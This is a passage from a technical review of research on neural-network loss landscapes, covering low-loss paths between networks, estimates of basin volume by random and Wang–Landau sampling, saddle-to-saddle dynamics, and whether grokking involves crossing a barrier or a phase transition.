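This is stronger evidence than a correlation, since creating a barrier changed the behaviour. However, the term measures the barrier on images with boxes, so it also directly penalises some ways of using the box. It also doesn't determine what the network learns instead. In another dataset, a matching picture of clothing accompanied each photograph. Networks given the same treatment were 74.6% accurate without the clothing but 28.2% accurate with it, so they hadn't learned to ignore the clothing. Lubana and colleagues normally add a second term that encourages the network to treat images with and without the shortcut alike.

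Their definition of a mechanism is also too coarse to tell general algorithms apart. Two networks count as similar if the same changes to the input leave their performance unaffected. Clock and Pizza networks can both add correctly, and changing either number changes the answer for both, so they would probably count as similar even though they compute the sum differently. Neither of these studies tests whether paths can distinguish such algorithms.

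### A proof and its correction

Lubana and colleagues also offer a proof that, with enough parameters, a low-loss path always joins networks with different mechanisms. A commenter on the LessWrong post who had cited this result later wrote that the proof fails. The proof relies on a theorem from *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*. According to the commenter, that theorem assumes that a network of the minimum size has only one perfect fit, apart from reorderings of its neurons. If so, the theorem doesn't cover tasks with several distinct solutions, which are the ones at issue.

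The commenter then read *On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (2019), which the proof also cites, and concluded that it supports the claim, but only for a network with a layer of two hidden neurons per training example. Nguyen (2021), in *A Note on Connectivity of Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning*, reduced the required width to n + 1 neurons in the first hidden layer for n training examples.

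Nguyen's proof relies on the spare neuron because having more neurons than training examples guarantees that at least one neuron's outputs on those examples are a weighted sum of the others'. We can gradually reduce that neuron's outgoing weights to zero and adjust the others' to compensate, keeping the loss constant. Its incoming weights then have no effect, so we can change them freely. By repeating this, we can change the first layer of one network until it matches the other's, and the earlier theorem connects the remaining layers.

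With only n neurons, the argument can fail. For some datasets, swapping two neurons in a two-layer network gives another perfect fit, but no zero-loss path connects it to the original. The two networks differ only in the order of their neurons, so the lack of a zero-loss path between networks doesn't imply that they use different algorithms.

The theorem has little bearing on the networks in these experiments. It requires layers that narrow toward the output and an activation function that always increases, which excludes the ordinary ReLU. The modular addition transformer of Nanda and colleagues also has far fewer hidden neurons than training examples. Whether its memorising and general solutions are connected is therefore an empirical question.

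### Two circuits at one minimum

*The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape* examines a single basin more closely, using the network that had learned to classify images by both digit and pattern. The two tasks were similarly complex, each with an effective dimension of very roughly 100.

The researchers moved the trained network's weights in directions that disabled one circuit and preserved the other. The loss rose, though only to about a tenth of the loss of the disabled circuit on its own. They had expected it to stay flat, since the remaining circuit could still do the task. Near the minimum, the loss rose about as steeply in these directions as in the ten or so steepest directions of the Hessian. Farther out, the researchers found two canyons, one for each circuit, whose floors sloped down to the shared minimum.

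A simple function has the same shape. Take the two circuits from the post's calculation, which fail independently on 10% of the images each. Let x and y measure how far each circuit has been disabled, from 0 (intact) to 1 (off). If the failure rates rise with the squares of x and y, the loss is

L(x, y) = (0.1 + 0.9x²)(0.1 + 0.9y²) log 10.

The canyon floor slopes: with x = 0, the loss rises tenfold as y goes from 0 to 1. The curvature across the canyon is also ten times as large at y = 1 as at the minimum. The minimum is a round bowl with equal curvature in both directions, so you can't tell from its shape there that the network has two separate circuits. If each circuit were perfect on its own, the 0.1 terms would vanish and the loss would be proportional to x²y², whose canyons have flat floors.

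This is a single basin with two algorithms at its lowest point under the visible-basin definition, but the commenter would count the combination as a third algorithm with its own basin. They disagree only about names, since both sides can accept that the trained network contains two working circuits and that training improved both.

*How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) gives a related result for ensembles, which are groups of networks that pool their predictions. Restricting the members to one connected basin made the ensembles perform worse. Training the members to imitate networks from other basins reduced this gap while keeping them in their own basin. The paper conjectures that what networks learn in other basins is at least partly available in any given one. Networks that share a basin can therefore compute different functions.

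### Low-loss paths for modular addition

Tian and colleagues looked for paths between transformers trained separately on addition modulo 97, using an architecture they also used to reproduce grokking. Their method moves one network toward the other a layer at a time while keeping the loss low. Along the paths, the loss stayed below 0.0015 and accuracy stayed above 99.85% on all 9,409 pairs, so there were at most 14 wrong answers at any point. Ten repetitions gave similar results.

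One conjecture is that all networks below a certain loss form one connected region. An experiment supports this for networks that answer the whole addition table correctly. It doesn't connect a network that has memorised half the table to one that also answers the other half correctly, the transition that occurs in grokking. A second experiment connected two networks on the training half of the table for xʸ modulo 97. This is closer to the grokking case, but it doesn't show that the two networks ran different algorithms.

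If the training region is also connected, then every algorithm that fits the training data lies in the same basin by the threshold definition, and knowing the basin would not help us predict which one the network learns.

### Misaligned regions as a cause of grokking

Tian and colleagues try to use low-loss regions for prediction by comparing the region where networks fit the training pairs with the region where they fit the validation pairs, which are held out of training. The more networks lie in one region but not the other, the more misaligned the regions are. A grokking network enters the training region first and reaches the overlap later. On this account, misalignment is the root cause of grokking, while the learning rate, weight decay and initial weights only affect how the network moves through the regions.

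The main evidence comes from comparing two ways of splitting the addition table. Training on a random half led to grokking, but training on a half from a split that always kept (a, b) and (b, a) together did not, even after 150,000 epochs. The number of training pairs, the architecture and the optimiser settings were the same in both cases.

The special split makes the training set more repetitive, because a + b = b + a. To measure this, the researchers calculated coverage, the share of pairs, ignoring order, for which at least one version is in the training set. They then varied the size of a random training set and, separately, the share of reversed pairs that they kept together:

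| Training set | Coverage | Clear grokking? |
|---|---|---|
| Random 45% | 0.695 | yes |
| Random 40% | 0.637 | no |
| Half, with 60% of reversed pairs together | 0.680 | yes |
| Half, with 70% together | 0.648 | no |
| Half, with all together | 0.500 | no |

In both series, grokking appeared at a coverage between about 0.65 and 0.68. The simplest explanation is that the special split acts like a smaller training set, since a random 30% of the table has almost the same coverage, 0.508. The volume hypothesis, the partial-circuit argument and circuit efficiency all predict that too little data favours memorisation, so this result doesn't support an explanation based on low-loss regions over any of them.

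The threshold may also depend on the optimiser settings, since these networks were trained without weight decay. Nanda and colleagues' networks grokked on a random 30% of a slightly larger table, with a weight decay of 1. Showing that the special split itself prevents grokking would require repeating the experiment with strong weight decay.

The claim about misalignment partly restates what it is meant to explain. The regions are misaligned if some network fits the training pairs without fitting the others, as any network that has memorised but not yet generalised does. Any delay between memorising and generalising therefore implies misalignment, whatever caused the delay.

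Misalignment also doesn't distinguish grokking from permanent memorisation. Under the special split, the networks fitted the training pairs but failed on the rest, so the regions were clearly misaligned, yet the networks didn't grok. Tian and colleagues attribute this to insufficient information in the training set. Even with enough information, they say, misaligned regions can lead to four outcomes: prompt generalisation, grokking, permanent memorisation and failure to fit the training data. The outcome depends on the path the network takes, which the regions alone don't determine.

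The account makes one falsifiable prediction, that as the dataset grows, the regions will shrink and become aligned until no choice of optimiser settings produces grokking. To test this, the researchers trained networks on increasingly large parts of a table for xʸ modulo 1997, with a grid of 121 combinations of learning rate and weight decay for each size. Runs that only memorised became rarer and eventually disappeared, while runs that promptly generalised became more common. None of these runs grokked at any dataset size. When the researchers made the task easier by changing the modulus to 997, grokking appeared at intermediate sizes.

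These results fit the prediction, but runs that couldn't fit the training data also became common as the table grew. A more direct test, which trained networks to lower the training loss while raising the validation loss, had the same problem. With the smallest part of the table, training accuracy was close to 100% and validation accuracy close to zero, so solutions that fit only the training half were easy to find. With the largest part, both were close to zero. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that this could reflect a general loss of trainability instead of better alignment. A convincing test would need a network that still fits the training half of the largest part but cannot be trained to fail on the other half.

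## Does basin volume predict what gradient training finds?

We can test the volume hypothesis without deciding where one basin ends and the next begins. Randomly sampling parameter settings that fit the training data shows whether most of them generalise. If training is sensitive to volume, the networks it finds should resemble these random samples. Several groups have compared the two, and their results at first seem to contradict each other.

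### Guessing until a network fits

The simplest way to randomly sample networks that fit the training data perfectly is called guess and check. We draw every parameter from a fixed distribution, test the network on the training examples, and start again unless it gets them all right. The networks that pass are a random sample of all the perfect fits, weighted by that distribution, and are found without using gradients.

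Chiang and colleagues used a version of this method to find that random guessing can match SGD on small training sets. Scherlis and Belrose describe that version as accepting a network if its training loss is below a threshold.

Peleg and Hein (2024), whose experiments Pakman and colleagues describe, reached the opposite conclusion. They drew random networks until one made no training errors on a two-category task with at most 32 training examples. These networks generalised worse than networks trained with SGD. Peleg and Hein argue that the earlier positive result disappears with proper initialisation and a normalised loss. The loss needs normalising because scaling up a network's scores lowers it without improving any answer. Their wider networks generalised better when trained with SGD but not when drawn at random, so the benefit of width depended on the optimiser, which the volume hypothesis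 treats as secondary.

A defender of the hypothesis can reply that 32 examples are too few. Suppose one random network in a billion computes the right function and the rest are wrong on 10% of inputs. A wrong network passes a check on 32 examples with probability 0.9³², or about 3.4%, so about 34 million wrong networks pass for every right one. With 197 examples, about equal numbers of right and wrong networks pass. With 300, right networks outnumber wrong ones by about 50,000 to 1 among those that pass. If the right function were a thousand times rarer, reaching the same ratios would take only about 66 more examples. Berchenko (2024) and Buzaglo and colleagues (2024), whose work Pakman and colleagues discuss, use this kind of argument to show that guess and check generalises if the right function is simple enough to turn up reasonably often.

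So volume could favour poor solutions at 32 examples and good ones at 300. But SGD found better networks using the same 32 examples, so something other than volume led it to them in that experiment.

Guess and check is too slow to show what happens with more data. If random networks answered at random, fitting 32 examples would take about 4 billion guesses with two categories and 10³² with ten. Random networks are more likely to compute simple functions, so simple tasks take fewer guesses, but Pakman and colleagues still consider the method infeasible for larger datasets and more categories.

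### Measuring volumes too small to hit by chance

Physicists have the same difficulty with rare arrangements of atoms, and one of their solutions is Wang–Landau sampling. This method steers a random walk toward the kinds of states it has visited least, then calculates the volume of each kind from how much steering it needed. Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, applied it to a small network that classifies points on a spiral. Among the networks with no training errors, the most common kind had very high test accuracy, and this accuracy was even higher in deeper networks.

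Yang, Zhang and colleagues extended the approach to four tasks in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability* (2025). They treated the parameters as the positions of particles and the training loss as their energy. The entropy of a kind of network is then the logarithm of the volume it fills in parameter space. At low training loss, the states with the highest entropy generally performed better on test data than networks trained with SGD and similar methods. They called this the high-entropy advantage and found it more pronounced in narrower networks. According to Pakman and colleagues, the advantage disappeared in one of Yang and colleagues’ examples once the network was wide enough.

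Their result suggests that good solutions are plentiful, as the volume hypothesis claims, so a method with no preference for them would still find them. But if training picked solutions in proportion to volume, trained networks would perform like the most common solutions. Peleg and Hein found that training did better than random draws, and Yang and colleagues found that it often did worse. Both results are evidence that gradient training doesn't sample by volume.

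Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the difference, since they regard Yang and colleagues' datasets as large. But one of those datasets had only 40 points, and another had 250 images of digits. The network for the digits was also small, with 362 parameters, or about 0.7 images per parameter, so the number of examples relative to the size of the network may matter as much as the number of examples.

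### Counting binary networks

To test their explanation, Pakman and colleagues measured volumes at sizes between these two extremes. They used small image classifiers in which every weight is either 1 or −1, so volume is just a count of networks. The smallest classifier has 75,958 weights, which gives 2^75,958 possible networks, or about 10^22,866. Binary weights also rule out the rescaling that makes volume ambiguous in ordinary networks. Every network of a given architecture has the same norm, so low norm can't explain why one kind of solution is more common.

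Let A be the number of training images a network gets right and Q the number of test images. The aim is to estimate g(A, Q), the number of networks with each combination. The estimate starts at 1 everywhere, and the walk starts from some network w. Each step has four parts:

1. Flip a few randomly chosen weights, usually between three and nine, to get a new network w′.
2. Count its correct answers, A′ and Q′.
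3. Move to w′ with probability min(1, g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′)), and otherwise stay at w.
4. Multiply the estimate g for the current combination by a factor f, which starts at about 2.718.

Suppose we estimate that one combination is a million times as common as another. The walk then accepts every proposed move from the common combination to the rare one, but only one in a million of the proposed moves back. If the estimate is right, this exactly offsets the difference in numbers, and the walk visits both equally often. If the estimate for some combination is too low, the walk visits it too often, and each visit raises the estimate.

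When the visits are roughly even, the method replaces f with its square root, resets the visit counts and continues with finer corrections. Pakman and colleagues stopped when log f reached 2⁻¹⁷. They ran several walks in parallel over overlapping ranges of accuracy and let them exchange networks. Every step requires checking the network on all the training and test images, so the slowest case took 645 hours, or almost 27 days.

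They did this for three architectures, with 30, 300 and 600 training images from MNIST or from Fashion-MNIST, a similar set with pictures of clothing. They then compared the most common test accuracy among perfect fits with the average accuracy after gradient training. The table gives both as percentages, with the most common accuracy first and the result of full-batch gradient descent second:

| Images and architecture | 30 examples | 300 examples | 600 examples |
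|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5 / 58.7 | 66.6 / 83.2 | 75.0 / 88.5 |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5 / 55.2 | 70.5 / 78.8 | 72.9 / 85.5 |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9 / 59.5 | 68.7 / 84.1 | 77.1 / 89.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7 / 58.8 | 62.1 / 76.5 | 67.3 / 76.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4 / 53.6 | 61.5 / 72.8 | 65.6 / 71.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4 / 61.2 | 62.0 / 77.5 | 68.1 / 79.6 |

With 30 examples, gradient descent is ahead by 27 percentage points on average. The lead falls to 14 points with 300 examples and 11 with 600. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser is essential when data are scarce, and that the architecture's bias toward certain functions matters more as the data increase. The counts become more concentrated around the most common accuracy as the training set grows, so random draws would give more consistent results.

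### How far the gap closes

Gradient training still leads in every case with 600 examples. The gap shrinks less regularly than the averages suggest. Pakman and colleagues also trained each network with SGD, which gives 12 gaps for each dataset size, and 4 of the 12 grew between 300 and 600 examples. They claim only that the gap generally shrinks, and nobody has measured whether it would close with the full 60,000 images.

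A shrinking gap in percentage points can also be misleading, because two methods whose accuracies both approach 100% must get closer together. On MNIST with 30 examples, the test error rate is 71.5% for the most common base network and 41.3% for gradient descent, a ratio of 1.7. With 600 examples, the error rates are 25.0% and 11.5%, a ratio of 2.2. Measured by this ratio, the advantage of gradient descent grows between 30 and 600 examples for all three architectures on MNIST and shrinks for all three on Fashion-MNIST.

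One idea is that batch noise helps a network find large regions. SGD was usually closer than full-batch gradient descent to the most common accuracy, but only because it generalised worse. Full-batch training had the higher average accuracy in 16 of the 18 cases. In these networks, gradient training doesn't need batch noise to do better than a random draw.

The experiments don't measure how rare the solutions found by training are. In each case, Pakman and colleagues counted only networks whose test accuracy fell within a window ten percentage points wide. With 30 examples, the trained networks lie far outside that window, so we know that the most common solutions are worse than the trained ones, but not how many times more common they are.

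They also caution that ordinary networks, unlike theirs, have continuous weights. In a binary network, the smallest change flips a weight from one extreme to the other, so the perfect fits can't form a smooth surface along which training could drift. The effects of architecture also vary between studies. Greater depth helped in Zhang's spiral task, mostly hurt in Peleg and Hein's experiments, and had mixed effects in Pakman and colleagues' experiments. Greater width improved the most common solutions in five of the six comparisons in the table, but Peleg and Hein saw no such benefit for random draws.

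### The volume around a single network

Scherlis and Belrose started with trained networks and estimated the chance of drawing a similar network at random. From the trained parameters, they picked a random direction and searched for the distance r at which the network's predictions had changed by a set amount. With N parameters, the volume of the region within these distances is proportional to the average of rᴺ over all directions. They normally weighted this volume by the initialisation distribution, which makes it a probability.

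The average is hard to estimate, because a few very long directions can contribute almost all of it. For example, an ellipsoid in 10,000 dimensions might have a radius of 1 along half its axes and 2 along the other half. A random direction mixes all the axes and nearly always gives a distance of about 1.26, whereas a sphere with the same volume has a radius of about 1.41. Volume scales with the 10,000th power of the radius, so this small difference makes the typical estimate too low by a factor of about 10^485.

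Scherlis and Belrose reduced the error by sampling flat directions more often and correcting for the extra sampling. They found those directions using the records of recent gradient sizes that the Adam optimiser already keeps. The estimates rose considerably, which suggests they improved, because this method is very unlikely to overestimate by much. But they say it is still unclear how close the estimates are to the true volumes.

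The estimated probability was lower for networks that had learned more. For the language model Pythia 31M, it dropped rapidly at the start of training and then declined smoothly. This fits the idea that a network that has learned more takes longer to describe. Training therefore moves toward less probable networks as it lowers the loss. This is compatible with the volume hypothesis, which is only about which network training picks from those that fit equally well.

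The image classifier that Scherlis and Belrose poisoned to generalise badly shows why that condition matters. It ended with a smaller volume than the normal classifier, as the hypothesis predicts, but its volume was larger for much of training. They think the extra term in its loss held back all learning at first. Its volume became the smaller of the two at around step 30,000, when its losses on ordinary held-out images and on the poisoned ones diverged strongly.

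These estimates start from networks that training has already found, so they don't test whether volume predicts what training finds. As a more direct test, Scherlis and Belrose suggest taking a trained network's behaviour and estimating the volume of all the starting points from which training leads to it. That volume would be almost exactly the probability that training produces the behaviour. If it matched the volume of the final region across several kinds of solution, that would be strong evidence for the hypothesis.

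### General solutions outnumber memorising ones

Zhang and colleagues, who built the WanD optimiser, also measured the volumes of memorising and general solutions in a network that groks. They used a one-layer transformer like that of Nanda and colleagues and three tasks modulo 67: x + y, x² + y and x³ + xy² + y. Half of each table served as training data. They used the particle version of Wang–Landau sampling to estimate the entropy for every combination of training loss and test accuracy. They confined each layer's parameters to a range slightly wider than normal training reaches, because the volume could otherwise be infinite. The measurement for x + y took 60 million updates, or about 6,000 hours on a graphics card.

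For x + y and x² + y, the most common networks at low training loss were general solutions. Networks trained with AdamW also learned these two tasks, after a delay. AdamW-trained networks never learned x³ + xy² + y, and the most common networks at low training loss didn't generalise on it either. Some less common networks reached about 20% test accuracy on that task, compared with 1.5% for guessing. So volume correctly predicted whether training would eventually generalise on all three tasks. Three tasks is a small sample, but this counts as a prediction because the volumes don't depend on what AdamW does.

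Zhang and colleagues also looked for an entropy barrier, which would exist if there were many memorising solutions and even more general ones, but very few with test accuracies in between. A network moving at random would then seldom cross from memorising to general solutions, even if the training loss stayed low the whole way. They found no such barrier, since volume didn't shrink along the route and the training loss didn't rise. This contradicts Rubin and colleagues (2023), who concluded that grokking requires crossing a free-energy barrier, though Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that differences in architecture and data may explain the disagreement.

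Yet networks trained with AdamW first reduced the training loss while test accuracy stayed low. They remained for a long time among memorising solutions that are far rarer than general ones at the same loss, and only later moved to the general solutions. Zhang and colleagues compare this to glass, which forms when a liquid cools too fast for its molecules to arrange themselves into a crystal. The crystal would be more stable, but the molecules in the glass barely move, so the glass can last for a very long time.

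When the researchers held the parameter norm at 30, AdamW stayed close to the most common solutions throughout and the delay almost vanished. Every network in this experiment had the same norm, so low norm can't explain why general solutions were more common. Efficiency could explain it, since Zhang and colleagues argue that an efficient rule leaves more weights free to vary. Volume and circuit efficiency would then favour the same solution for the same reason. However, the sampler found no strongly memorising networks at this norm, so the experiment can't show which AdamW would learn if both a common rule and a rare lookup table were available.

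### The right endpoint by a different route

These measurements give both sides some support. A defender of the volume hypothesis can point out that general solutions outnumber memorising ones, that no barrier separates them, and that training eventually reaches the region with the most volume. A critic can answer that sampling by volume would almost always pick a general solution as soon as the training loss was low, so there would be no delay before generalisation. On this argument, grokking shows that volume fails to describe training, because a run stopped during the delay yields a lookup table, which sampling by volume would almost never pick.

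Volume may thus predict where training ends without predicting its path or how long it takes. The entropy measurements don't include dynamics, so they can't show what eventually moves the network. In *Tunneling the Loss Landscape*, Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained 20 transformers on x² + y modulo 67 with full batches and measured how far the parameters moved in each 20-epoch window. This distance fell from about 1 to about 0.01 in the first 100 epochs, as the networks memorised the training data. By epoch 10,000 it was close to 0.0001.

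They also measured how straight the path was, using a dimension that is 1 for a straight path and 2 for a random walk. A random walk scores 2 because its distance from the start grows only as the square root of the path's length. They added a tiny amount of noise to make the measurement informative, with no visible effect on performance. The dimension fell to almost 1 once training accuracy reached 99%, and rose again only after the networks had generalised. During the delay, the networks therefore moved slowly along a nearly straight path, which fits a slow drift under a weak, steady force better than a random walk.

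Random movement can still shorten the delay if it is large enough. When the path became too straight, Chan and colleagues randomly swapped the values of about 1% of the parameters in each layer, rejecting any swap that raised the loss above its initial value. The networks generalised much sooner, and strong random noise had a similar effect. Swapping values leaves the parameter norm unchanged, so the swaps didn't work by directly reducing it. This is what we would expect if general solutions fill most of the nearby volume, since a random disturbance would then be more likely to move a memorising network toward them than away. It also suggests that training is more sensitive to volume when random disturbances keep moving the network, which doesn't happen in ordinary full-batch training.

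How well volume predicts the outcome therefore depends on how long training runs. For a run of unlimited length on one of the three tasks, volume predicts the outcome correctly. For a run of fixed length, we also need to know how fast the optimiser moves, which volume doesn't measure. Even for long runs, the agreement may be partly due to weight decay. The general solution in these tasks is both more common and more efficient, so we can't tell which property leads AdamW to it.

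### Equal accuracy in different networks

Nearly all these studies sort networks by test performance. This separates networks that memorise the training data from networks that learn a rule, but it groups together all networks that generalise perfectly. Those networks may be very different from one another, and the ones that training finds may not be typical of the group.

Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *The Grokked Illusion*, compared two such networks on addition modulo 67. One was trained with AdamW, and the other came from entropy sampling and represented the most common kind of solution among the samples. Both had a norm of 30 and 100% test accuracy. The researchers then trained each network to memorise 500 random new examples while still training it on the original training pairs. Both networks kept 100% accuracy on those pairs, but accuracy on the original test pairs fell to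 about 75% for the AdamW network and about 95% for the sampled one. The difference was smaller when the new examples followed a rule, addition modulo 37, with the AdamW network keeping about 97% and the sampled network nearly 100%.

Their weights also differed. The researchers measured effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions a table of weights uses. For the weights that determine what the attention heads look for, it was 2.2 in the AdamW network and 96.8 in the sampled one. *The Grokked Illusion* interprets the higher number as a richer representation that protects what the network has learned. But much of that rank may come from random values in weights that don't matter. Sampling by volume leaves such values in place, while weight decay would remove them, and a table of this size filled with independent random numbers has an effective rank of about 103.

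The comparison involved only one network of each kind, and their training losses weren't quite equal. It also doesn't identify the algorithms, so both networks may add numbers on circles in much the same way. But it shows that two networks with the same norm and the same perfect score can behave quite differently under further training. If the sampled network is typical, AdamW found an unusual kind of general solution, and volume predicted that the solution would be general but not which kind it would be.

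Researchers could use the same sampling methods to study algorithms directly. Wang–Landau sampling works with any quantity we can calculate from a network, so they could replace test accuracy with the score that Zhong and colleagues use to tell Clock networks from Pizza networks. This would show which kind fills more volume among networks that add correctly. Zhong and colleagues found that the kind training produces depends on details of the architecture. If volume decides between the two, the kind that fills more volume should change with those details in the same way.

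## Do other abrupt changes in training require crossing a barrier?

Gradient descent can produce a sudden drop in the loss without jumping from one basin to another. This happens near a saddle, a point where the gradient is zero but the loss falls in at least one direction. A network that passes close to a saddle slows down, then speeds up again without going uphill. In a basin surrounded by a barrier, every way out goes uphill first, so a network needs noise or large steps to escape.

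Gradient descent with full batches and very small steps never increases the objective it minimises, so if an abrupt change still happens, the network hasn't crossed a barrier in that objective. With weight decay, the objective is the penalised loss, which is the training loss plus γ/2 times the squared norm of the weights. It can have barriers where the training loss has none. The delay near a saddle grows only logarithmically as the initial weights shrink, while the delay before noise carries the network over a barrier grows exponentially as the noise gets weaker.

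### Two sudden drops on one downhill path

Suppose a network with two layers and no nonlinear operations has to learn two independent patterns. Pattern k has a target strength sₖ, which depends on how strongly the data show it. The network's current strength aₖ is the product of one weight from each layer. If those two weights start equal, squared error and very small steps give

daₖ/dt = 2aₖ(sₖ − aₖ).

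Each pattern therefore grows exponentially at first, at a rate of 2sₖ, and levels off at its target. With targets of 4 and 1, and all weights starting at 0.001, training goes as follows:

| Time | First pattern | Second pattern | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 8.5 |
| 2.5 | 3.97 | 0.00015 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 0.022 | 0.48 |
| 9 | 4.00 | 0.985 | 0.0001 |

Between times 2.5 and 5, the loss falls by about 4% while the second pattern grows about 145-fold. During this period, the network is near a saddle where it has learned the first pattern but not the second. Starting the weights at 0.0001 would delay the first drop in loss by about 0.6 and the second by 2.3 without changing the landscape. If the two targets were equal, the network would learn both patterns in a single drop.

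Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, extend this picture to convolutional and attention-based networks. They prove that any point of zero gradient in a narrow network has a counterpart in a wider network, where the extra units add nothing. These counterparts are usually saddles. A network that moves from one saddle to the next therefore tends to use one effective unit (a neuron, convolutional kernel or attention head), then two, and so on.

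In linear networks, the data separates the drops, as in the example, while in simplified attention layers the random initial weights do. Suppose two heads start with strengths of 0.012 and 0.010, and each strength w grows at the rate w². When the first head's strength shoots up, at about time 83, the second has only reached 0.06. A 20% difference in initial strength is enough to determine which head learns the task first, much as the initial strength of a frequency predicts whether it survives in modular addition.

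The linear model can also predict the behaviour of nonlinear networks. *Position*, the 2025 paper on simplified linear networks, describes how Nam and colleagues fitted their model to the first skill that a two-layer ReLU network learned on parity tasks of different frequencies. The model then accurately predicted how the other skills emerged. The network learned the more frequent skills first, as expected if frequency sets the growth rate.

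The theory is less complete for deep networks. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) analyses only the escape from the first saddle, and *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes a proof covering all of training as an open problem. The account would fail for a particular plateau if a network trained with full batches and small steps never left it, but a network trained with noise did.

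### How weight decay can create a barrier

A product of two weights can grow from any nonzero start if the pull of the data is stronger than the weight decay. A product of three behaves differently. Suppose three equal weights w have to multiply to 1, with γ = 0.1. The penalised loss is

½(1 − w³)² + 0.15w².

For small w, the penalty grows as w² and the benefit only as w³, so the penalty outweighs the benefit. The penalised loss rises from 0.5 at w = 0 to 0.5005 at w = 0.1, then falls to about 0.145 near w = 0.96. This barrier is tiny compared with the drop beyond it, but without noise it determines what the network learns. If w starts at 0.05, it shrinks to zero, and if it starts at 0.2, the network learns the product.

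The same thing happens in the model with a table and a rule. With at least two training examples, a two-part rule grows from any positive starting size, because weight decay makes the pure table a saddle of the penalised loss. A three-part rule grows after memorisation only if each part is larger than a threshold of about 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. If every part starts at 0.01, weight decay is weak, and the rule is still weak when the table fits the data, each part will have reached 1/(100 − n) by then. This exceeds the threshold if n is more than about 50. With 40 examples, the network ends as a pure table, while with 60 the rule ends up supplying about 98% of each answer.

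No network crosses the barrier in either case. The final algorithm changes abruptly with dataset size because the size affects which side of the barrier training reaches first. Finding a barrier, or a sharp threshold in the final result, therefore doesn't show that a network crossed one.

### Networks trapped on purpose

In *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) propose that a grokking network stays in a metastable state until the noise of SGD carries it over a barrier. A metastable state is stable against small disturbances but is not the best available. They studied linear networks with three layers and 170 parameters that had to learn two patterns of slightly different strength.

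To trap a network, the researchers trained it with weight decay strong enough to eliminate the weaker pattern, then reduced the decay to γ = 0.32 and continued training. The network took about 5,500 epochs to recover the pattern, and networks that had lost both patterns needed more than 10,000 epochs. But networks that started from ordinary random weights learned both patterns in about 10 epochs, so in this task a network gets trapped only when the experiment deliberately puts it in that state.

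As in Kozyrev's formula, the escape time τ should grow exponentially with the barrier height divided by the noise strength T, so a plot of ln τ against 1/T should be a straight line whose slope is the barrier height. T is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. Ersoy and Wiesner varied the learning rate from 0.0005 to 0.005 and found a nearly straight line (R² = 0.991). This fits their account, but the line has only five points, each an average over 50 runs, and the batch size stayed at 64. Varying the batch size at a fixed learning rate would be a cleaner test, because a smaller learning rate slows every kind of movement.

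The slope gives a barrier of 0.15, about 50 times the 0.003 they calculate for the easiest way out. They attribute the gap to the many other directions in parameter space. In their formula, however, those directions multiply the escape time by a constant, which shifts the line without changing its slope. For the weaker pattern at γ = 0.32, the formula also gives the trapped state a lower penalised loss than the state it escapes to, about 0.32 when the network hasn't learned the pattern and 0.34 when it has.

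Their closest imitation of grokking used only 25 training examples. Test error stayed high for about 1,500 epochs and then fell sharply. But the batch size was again 64, so unless the batches repeated examples, each one contained the whole training set and there was no batch noise to push the network out of a basin.

The theory predicts that without noise, escape would take infinitely long. Nanda and colleagues' networks grokked when trained on full batches, which have no sampling noise. This counts against noise-driven escape as a general explanation, though adaptive optimisers can also produce instabilities. Ersoy and Wiesner suggest that the term "grokking" may cover several different processes, and noise-driven escape could still be one of them.

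Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, plotted the loss of transformers that grok along straight lines from points on the training path to the final network. The plots show two minima of the training loss, only one of which also has a low validation loss. The researchers concluded that the network is stuck in the minimum with the higher validation loss until it escapes. But a rise along a straight line doesn't rule out a curved path around it, and they warn against reading too much into such plots. They also trained on full batches by default, so batch noise couldn't have carried those networks over a barrier.

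Their curvature measurements suggest that the network drifted slowly for most of the delay. The smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian stayed close to zero and became clearly negative only during slingshots. Outside slingshots, then, the training loss had no direction of strong downward curvature for the network to follow. A saddle created by weak weight decay would produce much the same measurements, because its downward curvature is in the penalty and not in the training loss.

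### Is grokking a true phase transition?

In physics, a phase transition is first-order if the system switches between two distinct states that can coexist, as water and vapour do at the boiling point. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, argue that grokking is a first-order transition. Their theory describes networks trained with random noise until their statistics stop changing. They vary the noise, the amount of data or the width of the network, not the training time.

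In one task, the target function depended on a single direction in the input and had a linear and a cubic part. The researchers measured how closely each hidden neuron aligned with that direction. In theory, all neurons first fluctuate around zero alignment, and at a critical value a second group appears with an alignment of about 1 or −1. The two groups then coexist in the network, like droplets in vapour.

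They tested the theory on ensembles of 200 networks. The smallest networks had 700 hidden neurons and 150 inputs, and were trained on 3,000 examples. As they scaled up the networks and data together, the change became sharper, and the networks began to learn the cubic part at a noise variance of around 0.18. A second group of aligned neurons appeared, as predicted. The theory would have failed if the change had stayed gradual at larger scales, or if all the neurons had shifted together.

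The evidence for modular addition is weaker. In their main analysis, Rubin and colleagues solved equations for a network with the entire addition table modulo 401 as its training set, rather than training one. That leaves no unseen pairs, so the calculation can't show a delay between memorising and generalising. It shows that two kinds of neuron can be equally probable at some noise levels, but not that a network in training must cross a barrier to get from one to the other. Later entropy measurements on transformers showed no such barrier.

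Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, asked the narrower question of whether grokking becomes sharper without limit as the problem gets bigger. It should if grokking is a true phase transition, but if the change is only steep, the sharpness should level off. They kept a two-layer transformer fixed and varied the modulus p and the fraction of the addition table in the training set. They measured how organised each network was with a quantity m, the logarithm of the ratio between the variance in the five strongest directions of its internal activity and the variance in all the others.

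For each combination, they trained 50 networks and calculated

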